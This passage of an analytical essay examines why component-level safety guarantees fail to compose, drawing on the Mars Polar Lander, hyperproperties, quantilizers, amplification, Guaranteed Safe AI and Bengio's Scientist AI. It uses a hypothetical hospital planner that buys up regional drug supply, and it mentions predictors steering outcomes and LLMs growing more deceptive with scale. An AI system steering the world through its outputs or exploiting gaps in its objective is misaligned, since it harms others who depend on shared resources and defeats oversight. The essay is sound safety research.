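Engineers met this problem long before anyone built planners from LLMs. NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. The lander had sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm the cause, but it had little doubt that the engines had shut down too early, according to the laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

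Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes ground tests in which the sensors gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded. During the real descent, the legs would have unfolded well above the surface. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software probably began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

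Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, uses the loss as an example in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. The false signals were normal for such legs, and the software's engineers had been told that a signal meant the lander had touched down. By her account, the legs and the software both met their specifications. She calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to a *component failure accident*, in which something breaks.

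Other accounts are more critical of the software. JPL found that it did not behave as intended. Dr. Dobb's reports that it was supposed to ignore the false signals, but that the requirement did not describe them. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify that brief false signals would do no harm. JPL concluded that the sensor should have worked electrically, but that its design also made it more sensitive to noise than necessary.

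These accounts are compatible if the software met the specification its programmers were given but not the intention behind it. The lander is therefore a better example of parts that passed their checks than of parts with nothing wrong with them. It still resembles the hospital's case, where the scorer correctly calculates the share of days in stock but the staff wanted more than that.

Before the lander was lost, but after another Mars spacecraft failed in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look at the whole lander and examine how the landing might go wrong. They identified the dangerous interaction, listing a premature touchdown signal as one possibility, but ruled it out because the contractor reassured them about one part, the software, by describing it and its testing.

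A test of the complete system also missed the fault. According to SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during that test, so the false signals did not appear, and nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring. The engineers had in effect tested a slightly different spacecraft from the one they launched. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested its planner with a simulated ordering system that accepts only one order a day and then connected it to a real one that accepts fifty.

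#### Safety as a property of the system

Leveson distinguishes more generally between safety and reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxic gas over the neighbouring town. A system can also be safe without being reliable, since operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that is wrong for the situation.

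She therefore separates a system's requirements, which come from its purpose, from constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. The hospital wrote down the requirement to keep the drug in stock but left out the constraint that other hospitals must be able to get it too. Making each part of the planner more reliable would help it meet the requirement but not the constraint.

MIT News traces this approach, known as system safety, to engineers who worked on American ballistic missiles in the 1950s. Leveson told the trade magazine Control that safety is "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". This view fits the lander and the hospital well. Inspecting parts is still useful, because a faulty brake is dangerous in almost any car, but inspectors cannot learn from the brake alone whether the driver will have enough time to use it.

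### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

Passenger aircraft are very safe and contain many interacting parts, but regulators do not approve them by approving each part and adding up the results. The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, because it has to consider how the components behave and interact in one particular aircraft. An engine is itself a part of an aircraft, so the agency does not certify only whole systems, but a certificate for the engine does not make the aircraft around it safe.

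Rushby explains that engineers can usually, but not always, predict a system's behaviour from its components. This is good enough for a laptop that may occasionally freeze, but not for a property that must hold all the time, because the exceptions tend to come from interactions that nobody expected.

He divides those interactions into two kinds, which correspond closely to recombining a planner's parts and upgrading them. In the first kind, the parts affect each other along a path that nobody knew about. Recombination can create such a path, for example when a developer lets the proposer and the scorer share a memory and the proposer's notes start to influence the scores. In the second kind, something unexpected travels along a known path. This happened in the hospital's upgrade, when the LLM sent its buy-up plan to the search through the connection the old program had used for reorder levels.

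Even a simple safety device can fail in this way. Rushby analyses a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors are meant to receive the same input, perform the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. Suppose each processor rounds a number down to the nearest ten and the correct input is 47. A faulty connection sends 31 to one processor and 38 to the other. Both processors work correctly and answer 30, so the check passes, although the right answer is 40.

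Rushby found this case with a program that searches for hidden assumptions in a design. He notes that the usual simplified test, in which the processors add one to their input, would have missed it, because different inputs would then always give different answers. Engineers who know about the problem can fix it by having the processors compare their inputs too. A hospital that uses two copies of an LLM to check the same plan has a similar weakness if both copies depend on the same world model for their forecasts.

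### Properties of one run and properties of many

Proofs about software usually concern its *traces*. A trace is the sequence of states a system goes through in one run. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) distinguishes properties of single traces from properties of sets of traces.

A trace property is a rule that each run of a program obeys or breaks regardless of its other runs, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file." A system has the property if every possible run obeys the rule.

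The requirement that the average response time over all runs be under one second cannot be checked one run at a time, because a run with a ten-second delay may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. Many secrecy requirements are hyperproperties. *Noninterference*, for example, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. Checking it means comparing runs, because for every run there must be another in which those actions are missing and the other users see the same things.

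#### How two discreet programs reveal a secret

Two parts that each protect a secret when used alone can expose it when someone connects them. Suppose a hospital wants to hide whether it is about to run out of a drug. A computer flips a coin that comes up "yes" or "no". Program A publishes whether the coin matches the true answer, and program B publishes the coin's result.

| About to run out? (secret) | Coin | Program A publishes | Program B publishes |
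|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | same | yes |
| yes | no | different | no |
| no | yes | different | yes |
| no | no | same | no |

Program A's output is "same" half the time, whether or not the hospital is about to run out, and program B's output is just a coin flip. A tester could prove that each output alone reveals nothing about whether the hospital is about to run out. But a wholesaler who reads both outputs can work it out every time. The leak occurs because the programs share a coin, and it would vanish if each used its own.

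Properties of a single run can also be lost in this way, not only hyperproperties. Suppose one program reads files but never uses the network, and another uses the network but never reads files. Both obey a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. If the first program passes its data to the second, which sends it over the network, the combined system breaks the rule.

#### How an upgrade can break a hyperproperty

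The distinction matters more for upgrades. Programmers often use *refinement*, which means replacing a loosely specified part with a more definite one that does only things the old part was allowed to do. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement never breaks a trace property, since every run of the new system was already acceptable, but it can break a hyperproperty.

Their example is a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A refined version always outputs the secret bit. The old system could have produced any of these outputs, but the refined version reveals the secret.

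### Which kind of property is "does not steer the world"?

Steering power is measured by comparing what happens with a system to what would have happened without it. If a hospital that uses the planner had a drug in stock on 364 days last year, the cause could be the planner or plentiful supply. An inspector would need to compare many years with the planner to many without it to tell which, so "does not steer the world" is a property of a set of runs rather than of any single run.

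"Non-agentic" also requires a comparison. A part is non-agentic if it does not select its outputs for their effects, which one can write roughly as

P(output | input, effects) = P(output | input, effects′).

Here effects and effects′ are two different ways the part's outputs could influence the world. Given the same input, the part should produce each output with the same probability in both cases. This has the same form as a secrecy requirement in which the effects are the secret. It is also close to the causal test described earlier.

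A whole can lack either property even when all its parts have it. Touchette and Lloyd's switch example proves this for steering, because a sensor and a motor that separately have no steering power over the switch have one bit when connected. The hospital's planner is an example for "non-agentic" if its search counts as a non-agentic part.

An upgrade can also add steering without producing any new outputs. Suppose a hospital's advisory program prints one of ten acceptable ordering plans, chosen at random, and the hospital always follows it. A new version always prints the plan that earns one supplier the most money. The old version could have printed the same plan, so a reviewer who reads the printouts one at a time will find nothing unusual. But if the ten plans earn the supplier different amounts, the new version has log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of steering power in the supplier's favour.

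Some safety requirements are easier to monitor, such as "No hospital in the region goes more than ten days without the drug." This is a trace property, so an inspector can check it from one year's records. A hospital would be wise to set such limits as well as ask whether its planner's parts are non-agentic, because a limit on harm applies whether or not anything was steering towards that harm. But the order cap was also a trace property, and the planner reached the buy-up without breaking it, so a rule that is easy to check is useful only if it rules out the actual harm.

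A developer who proves that a predictor is non-agentic still has to show that the system around it is safe. LawZero has not yet completed this step for its own design.

### What has been proved, and what has not

Safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. A single counterexample proves this, and Spera's theorem, the two discreet programs and the switch each provide one. These examples do not show how often safe parts combine into an unsafe whole, so they do not support the stronger claim that such combinations are usually unsafe.

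Spera's experiments do not support the stronger claim either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* examines 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. In 42.6% of them, some step needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, like booking a flight once the price and visa requirements are known. The figure suggests that rules with several requirements are common, but it does not measure how many lead to anything forbidden. Spera labelled both collections of tasks with the same procedure, and checks on two further collections were still pending. Spera also has a provisional patent on the method, which makes independent replication more desirable.

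In Rushby's experience, though, engineers who predict a system's behavior from its components are right most of the time. Researchers have shown that people can deliberately combine AI models to get help that no single model would give, but we can't tell from a deliberate search how common bad combinations are.

A simple calculation shows what the stronger claim would depend on. Suppose each pair of parts has some small chance of interacting dangerously, independently of the others:

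| Chance that a pair is dangerous | 5 parts (10 pairs) | 50 parts (1,225 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.2% |

Each cell in the table gives the chance that the whole system contains at least one dangerous pair. These chances range from almost zero to near certainty, and nobody has measured the chance for real planners. The calculation ignores dangers that require three or more parts, and developers' efforts to choose parts that work well together.

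Even a very low rate of dangerous interactions may not make a planner safe, though, because the search picks the plan with the best score. Suppose only 1 plan in 100,000 exploits a dangerous interaction, but such plans score highest. A search that compares 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A search that compares a million will almost certainly find one and choose it. A tester who tried a few hundred random plans on either planner would probably conclude that the combination was safe.

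## When guarantees about the parts do carry over

Builders can sometimes prove that a whole planner has some property from proofs about its parts. The non-composition theorems rule this out only for proofs that ignore how the parts affect one another. Several methods take those effects into account, but each depends on something staying fixed. An upgrade to the hospital's planner can therefore leave one guarantee intact and invalidate another.

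### Contracts between parts

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a developer proves that each part behaves properly as long as its inputs meet stated conditions, then proves that the other parts always supply such inputs. The conditions and the guaranteed behaviour together form that part's contract.

Suppose the hospital's planner has two parts, a world model and an ordering part that does everything else. Orders arrive within the week, and the forecast use of the drug never exceeds 15 vials a week. The contracts are:

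- **World model.** If the hospital orders at most 20 vials in a week, the forecast of that week's closing stock is off by at most 5 vials.
- **Ordering part.** If the week starts with at least 1 vial, the part orders just enough to bring the forecast closing stock to 6, or nothing if the stock is already high enough.

The largest order it can need is 20 vials, which is 15 for the week's use and 5 to raise the stock from 1 to 6. The forecast is off by at most 5, so the week ends with at least 1 vial and the next week can start the same way.

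The hospital's proof starts from a first week with at least 1 vial and moves forward one week at a time. This keeps it from being circular, even though the accuracy of the forecasts depends on the size of the orders, which depends on the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Without a starting point, similar reasoning can lead to false conclusions. Suppose two programs each copy the other's last output. Each outputs 0 whenever the other's last output was 0, but it doesn't follow that both always output 0, since they may both start at 1 and stay there.

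The same method does not work for promises without a deadline. If a wholesaler promises to ship at some point after the hospital pays, and the hospital promises to pay at some point after the wholesaler ships, both can keep their promises without either ever acting.

Now suppose the hospital installs the LLM. Each order is capped at 20 vials. The old program sent at most one order a week, so the cap also limited the weekly total. The LLM proposes five orders of 20 in one week, which would take all 100 vials the region receives. The proof about the world model is still valid, but its condition no longer holds, so the forecast could be off by any amount. Someone would have to prove the ordering contract again, but nobody knows how to prove what an LLM will suggest.

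A developer can repair this with a filter that discards any plan for more than 20 vials a week before it reaches the world model. The condition then holds for every proposer, and the developer only has to prove that one line of code is correct. The filter also happens to block the regional buy-up, but it would block a large order in a real emergency as well. It protects only the conditions that somebody wrote down. If the forecasts were accurate only while no other hospital used the same planner, the filter would not keep them accurate once a neighbouring hospital started using it.

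### Losses that add up

Some guarantees weaken when parts are combined, but by a known amount. The best-known example is *differential privacy*, which limits how much a published answer can reveal about one person. A program M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

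If the privacy loss ε is small, the answer would look almost the same whether or not a given person's record was in the data. If a second answer has a loss of at most ε₂, the probabilities of the two answers together can differ by a factor of at most e^ε · e^ε₂ = e^(ε + ε₂), so the losses add.

Suppose the regional health authority answers the planner's questions about how many patients need the drug, and adds enough random noise to keep the privacy loss at 0.01 per answer. The old planner asks one question a week, so the loss adds up to 0.52 a year. The new one asks ten questions about each of 100 candidate plans, which brings the total loss to 10. A patient's record could then make some answers e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, so the guarantee would provide almost no protection. But if the authority stops after 100 answers, the total loss cannot exceed 1, and the factor stays below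 2.8.

This guarantee holds unusually well when parts are upgraded. The hospital can replace the proposer, the world model and the search without a new proof, because nothing the planner does with the answers afterwards can increase the loss. The guarantee does require every question to go through the authority's counter and each answer to use fresh random noise. The two discreet programs in the last section broke the second condition by sharing a coin, so their combined loss was above zero even though each program's own loss was zero.

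The same bookkeeping can limit some kinds of harm. Unlike the cap on single orders, a limit of 25 vials a week on the hospital's account restricts the total, however many orders the planner sends. To protect a shared supply, the limit has to cover everyone who draws on it, because four hospitals with separate 25-vial limits could still take all of the region's 100 vials.

Chances of harm can also be added. Suppose each of 200 orders has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious shortage, whatever the earlier orders were. Then the chance that any of them causes one is at most 2%, even if the orders affect one another. A similar question about risk across many predictions arises in the design for the Scientist AI.

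### Choosing at random among the better plans

A *quantilizer* limits harm without anyone having to specify the harm. It starts from a baseline of ordinary behaviour, such as the orders that pharmacists placed in past years. It ranks the baseline's plans by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it for objectives that omit something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a program that trades shares and whose objective counts the money it makes but not whether it causes a market crash.

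With q = 0.1, the plans in the best tenth each become ten times as likely as they were in the baseline, and all the others become impossible. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the baseline.

If the pharmacists' habits would lead to a regional buy-up once in 10,000 plans, the quantilizer chooses one at most once in 1,000. A search that compared enough plans drawn from the same baseline would choose a buy-up almost every time.

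The bound gets worse when the planner makes several choices in a row. Suppose it takes maximum-size orders three weeks in a row to cause a serious shortage, and pharmacists place such orders in one week out of ten, independently. The baseline chance of three in a row is 1 in 1,000. If the largest orders always score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 places one every week, so the shortage becomes certain. The factor by which the quantilizer can raise the risk has grown from 10 for one choice to 10³ = 1,000 for three.

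A hospital that wants to keep the overall factor at 10 must therefore share it among all the choices. With three choices, it can use q = 0.46 for each. With 52 weekly choices, it needs q = 0.96 for each, which means picking at random from all but the worst 4% of plans and gives up most of the benefit of planning. The hospital could instead apply the quantilizer once to plans for the whole year. This keeps the factor at 10, but the planner could no longer react freely to what happens during the year.

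The bound still holds after upgrades to the world model, the scorer or the search, because it applies to any ranking of the plans. The baseline, however, must not change. If the hospital draws its plans from the LLM instead of from past orders, and 1 in 20 of the LLM's suggestions is a buy-up, the quantilizer may choose a buy-up half the time.

The method also limits what the planner can achieve. If only one in a million baseline plans is useful, the quantilizer needs q = 0.000001 to choose one reliably, and the bound then allows expected harm up to a million times the baseline's.

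### Building a strong assistant from a trusted one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to preserve safety while turning a weak system into a strong one. It begins with an assistant that people trust on simple questions. In *amplification*, a person answers a harder question by dividing it among many copies of the assistant. In *distillation*, a new assistant learns to imitate the whole group, so it can answer such questions alone. The new assistant replaces the old one, and the process repeats. If the first assistant is aligned, meaning it tries to do what its users want, and both steps preserve alignment, then every later assistant is aligned too.

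Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that combining many calls to an aligned assistant does not necessarily produce an aligned whole. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules. If the replies include a restaurant order, the person's own taste in food does not affect it. Similarly, an assistant that sees only a fragment of a plan cannot apply its good intentions to what the whole plan does.

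Suppose the hospital splits the question of how to keep the drug in stock among a thousand calls. One call lists the wholesalers, another looks up delivery times, and another works out how many orders fit under the cap. Each answer is honest and harmless, but together they describe a plan to buy up the region's supply. A call that received the complete plan and the forecasts for other hospitals might flag the problem, but nothing in the method so far guarantees that any call receives both.

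Christiano replied that he was not relying on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with assistants that contain no harmful optimisation, then combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any. He agreed that aligned assistants could carry out harmful optimisation together, and that if they did, the method would have failed. He thought experiments were needed to settle whether people can divide up difficult thinking without this happening.

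This reply is coherent, but it adds a condition that the hospital's planner does not meet, because the planner's search optimises an incomplete objective even with a perfectly aligned proposer.

They also disagreed about distillation. Yudkowsky pointed out that a test can easily show that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it has no side effects, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would not have hidden side effects, but he argued that producing one would require an AI so powerful that its own safety would already be in doubt.

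Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He hoped that a stronger overseer could inspect each new assistant, and that researchers could find the situations in which it would behave badly. He called both problems hard. If each round has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds is only about 60%.

Even if both steps work, the guarantee applies only to one chain of training. If a hospital replaces its assistant with a better LLM from another company, the new model is outside that chain, so the proof about the old assistant does not cover it.

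### Proving a limit for the whole planner

Another approach is to leave the parts alone and check what the assembled system is about to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

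The hospital's specification might be that the chance of any other hospital going more than ten days without the drug this year is at most 1%. This is a threshold, whereas the planner's score can keep improving until it reaches 365 days. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system gains nothing by going beyond them.

They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to avoid a collision even if they cannot define what its camera software should recognise in every image. Likewise, the hospital can state a limit on shortages without defining what makes an LLM's suggestion good.

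The proof does not depend on how the AI produced the plan. The verifier would reject the regional buy-up whether a weak program, an LLM or a dishonest consultant proposed it. The hospital can therefore replace the proposer, or give the search more compute, without changing the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking each new AI system to cost much less once the specification and the tools exist.

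The verifier's world model is different, since every proof is relative to it. If a developer replaces it, the old proofs don't apply to the new model, and someone may have to rewrite the specification in the new model's terms. The hospital could avoid this by using a new world model for planning and keeping the old, audited one in the verifier. But the old model may not predict some of the harm that the new planner can cause.

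Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With daily steps for a year and ε = 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is only 69%. With ε = 1 in 10,000, it is 96%.

The calculation also requires ε to hold for the plans that the search actually selects, and these may change when the proposer is swapped. A hospital that measured ε on the old program's orders would have to measure it again on the LLM's.

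Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the world for signs that the model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. The hospital's backup could be the rule of reordering when two weeks' stock remains.

#### Whether anyone can build the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, since developers have to convince people that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs need fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not provide.

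A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that Dickson criticises a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dickson imagines proving that a piece of DNA is safe by simulating entire human bodies for years, whereas the proposal was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention one such narrow goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But narrower checks help the hospital only if it can find a narrow question that still covers the harm.

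Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in their paper. They write that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI could carry out dangerous plans reliably only if accurate world models were possible. This argument is weaker, because a model can be accurate enough to plan with but too opaque to audit. They rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the proof covers all possible worlds. The hospital's learned simulator is at level 1.

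People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For the hospital, the set must include panic buying. But if the model lets other hospitals hoard any amount, some of them may run out whatever the planner does, so no plan can be proved safe. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the original paper's authors, calls it "risible" to claim that people can build models that cover everything that might happen and still prove anything useful.

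A relative limit would avoid part of this difficulty. The hospital could require that its plan raise the chance of a shortage by at most one percentage point compared with doing nothing. The verifier would still have to predict how other buyers would respond to the plan.

The same commenter approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the hospital would need monitoring to find out if the model stopped being accurate.

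#### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt Dalrymple has led to develop these ideas. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025, it stopped selecting a team for an £18 million machine-learning project. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the project was meant to develop. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The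 programme now concentrates on open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and on applying those tools to cybersecurity.

Proofs about software avoid much of the difficulty with world models because a program's rules are known exactly. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Larger systems had always taken disproportionately more effort to verify, and ARIA's new programme is testing whether AI can change that. It is funding eight such projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

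The hospital's planner needs a guarantee about deliveries and other buyers, and progress on such guarantees is slower. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. One team from the first round interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. Ammann still lists drug supply chains among the possible applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

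### What to check again after a change

These methods fail under different changes, so a developer who replaces a part needs to know which guarantees relied on it. For the hospital, the answers would be roughly as follows:

| Change | Forecast contract, with filter | Privacy budget, with counter | Quantilizer | Whole-system verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proposer | Holds | Holds | Check again if it supplies the baseline | Holds if the model's error bound covers its plans |
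| New world model | Prove again | Holds | Holds | Prove again if the verifier uses it |
| New scorer | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds if the model's error bound covers its plans |
| More search | Holds | Holds, but may use up the budget sooner | Holds | Holds if the model's error bound covers its plans |
| New tool | Check again | Check again | Check again | Check again |

A new tool affects every column because it may let the planner bypass the safeguard. If the planner can email a wholesaler directly, its orders no longer have to pass through the filter or the verifier.

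Updating such a table by hand would be hard for a system that changes every week. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating the updates. Each safety claim would become a record of the property, how it was measured, the result, the test conditions, and a link to the evidence. The record would also include a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the tested file. If someone replaced the file, the hash would no longer match, showing that the test applied to the old part.

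The software then uses rules to calculate claims about the whole from claims about the parts. In Zhao's worked example, a chatbot has 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and a developer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software computes an overall accuracy of (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000 = 92%. This is the correct average for the documents, but the accuracy of the chatbot's answers also depends on what people ask. If half the questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents it draws on is only 87.5%.

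Another of Zhao's rules gives two models that vote together the lower of their robustness scores, but this is not necessarily a guarantee, because the pair can do worse than either model alone. Suppose the models score 0.8 and 0.6, where each score is the share of attacks the model handles correctly, and the pair succeeds only when both models do. If they fail on different attacks, the pair handles only 40%. A developer may choose the lower score as a cautious policy, but it needs its own proof before anyone relies on it.

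To save time, the software rechecks only the changed part and whatever depends on it, and reuses earlier results for the rest. It would miss the hospital's problem if the world model's record listed only its accuracy. The world model's file has not changed, so the software would reuse its old result, even though the LLM now sends it plans unlike any in the test. The record would also have to include the condition from the earlier contract, "at most 20 vials a week", and the software would have to check that the new proposer meets it.

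Zhao's method also includes monitoring after release. In the chatbot example, a factual error rate above 3% alerts the engineers, and one above 4% restores the previous version. A hospital could also restore its old proposer, but that would not undo the drug purchases it had already made. The chatbot is a single example, and Zhao does not claim it shows that the method will work everywhere.

The EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a hospital makes such a change itself, it takes on the provider's duties. The definition depends on the change's effect on the whole system, so adding a connection can count, as can adding a part.

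The rule would probably not have applied to the hospital's planner, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and the supply of water and electricity, but not the purchase of medicines. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as LLMs. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Connecting an unmodified LLM to an ordering system uses no training compute, so it would never cross this threshold.

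## The Scientist AI proposal as a test case

LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, has probably made the most detailed attempt so far to prove that a powerful part can stay non-agentic. The part is the predictor in the Scientist AI, a design Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. The predictor answers questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it. If the argument is right, the hospital could use such a predictor as its planner's world model and be fairly confident that this part had no goals. The hospital would still have to find out what the planner does with the forecasts.

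### How the predictor answers a question

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose there are two theories of why deliveries were late last winter, a factory closure with a weight of 0.7 and hoarding with a weight of 0.3. If the chance of another delay in March is 10% under the first theory and 50% under the second, the estimate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. A system that kept only the likelier theory would estimate 10%.

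The weights come from Bayes' rule. A theory gains weight if it makes the data more probable, and loses weight for every extra detail it needs. Together, the data and the starting weights determine one correct probability, called the posterior, for almost every question. In this proposal, a predictor is honest if it reports the posterior as closely as it can. Its answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

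A perfect predictor cannot choose an answer for its effects, because each question has only one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would therefore make the predictor more trustworthy, whereas LLMs have shown more deceptive behaviour as developers trained them with more computing power. But any real network only approximates the correct posterior, so the design's safety depends on what kinds of errors the network makes.

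### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X"

To keep the predictor from imitating people and their goals, its designers would record most of the training text as something a person said. If a wholesaler emails on 3 March that it has plenty of stock, they would record that the wholesaler wrote this on that date, which is true even if the wholesaler was lying. They would record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

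During training, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth could explain why somebody made it. The wholesaler may have written the email because its warehouse is full, or because it wanted to prevent panic buying. A pharmacist who asks whether the warehouse is full should then get the probability that it is, instead of a prediction of what a wholesaler would say.

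The 2026 paper specifies what this conversion of the data must achieve but does not provide an algorithm. It also assumes that the predictor will handle plain factual questions well in subjects where its data consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts explain claims efficiently. If a compound has some property, that one fact accounts for what hundreds of chemists wrote about it in different places. This argument is convincing for chemistry, but less so where every source has the same reason to mislead and nobody has checked, for instance if all wholesalers overstate their stock and no one counts it.

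### Training that ignores consequences

The most important requirement is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training, and they call a predictor with no stake in the results of its answers *disinterested*. The rule also covers choosing between saved versions of a network, so it would forbid the practice described earlier, in which a company kept the version whose published forecasts came true most often.

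The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If people later observe what an answer led to, they can add this to the data for a future training run, but not for the current one.

A forecast that can set off panic buying may have more than one accurate value. Suppose buyers stay calm if the hospital publishes a shortage risk below 50%, and the real risk is then 10%. If the published figure is 50% or more, they panic and the real risk is 90%. Both "10%" and "90%" would be accurate once published, so a predictor that could choose between them could cause or prevent a panic without being wrong. The design gives this choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit rules that people can audit, such as publishing the forecast that leads to less harm.

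A developer would also have to watch for selection outside the training code. If a company sells three predictors and keeps only the one whose customers have the best-stocked shelves, it is selecting for consequences, even though each training run followed the rule.

#### What the rule excludes in a random walk

Bengio and colleagues also formalize the rule and illustrate it with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor outputs a probability of a step to the right, and that output becomes the real probability as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Every output in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone does not prevent the predictor from steering the marker.

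The formal version relies on symmetry. Suppose the marker starts at 0 and nothing known in advance distinguishes left from right. Swapping the two directions throughout must then leave the predictor's answers unchanged. If it announces a 75% chance of a step right at −5, it must announce a 75% chance of a step left at +5. We can check four ways of answering against this condition:

| Rule the predictor follows | Announced chance of a step right at −5 | At 0 | At +5 | Meets the condition? |
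|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always announce 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steer to +10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steer to 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Steer to +10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

The condition rules out steering to +10 from everywhere, which is how we would expect a predictor with a goal to behave. But Bengio and colleagues point out that it still allows steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and that the protection depends on the number of symmetries, which they do not analyse. The last row of the table shows the effect of having only one symmetry. A predictor that meets the condition cannot favour +10 over −10, but it still tends to bring the marker to one of them, so the chance of reaching +10 falls by only about half.

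More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring, and a random shift after training makes every starting position equally likely. This makes all the positions interchangeable, so the predictor cannot steer towards any particular one.

The hospital's situation has fewer useful symmetries. If the records do not distinguish two wholesalers, the condition stops the predictor from favouring either. But full and empty shelves are not symmetric, because past deliveries make one more likely than the other. The condition does not apply to futures that the past already determines, and it probably gives little protection where the past makes one outcome much more likely.

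The posterior provably meets the symmetry condition, but a partly trained network almost certainly does not, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require symmetry only of the training process. They admit that this requirement is strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

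### The guardrail and the scaffold

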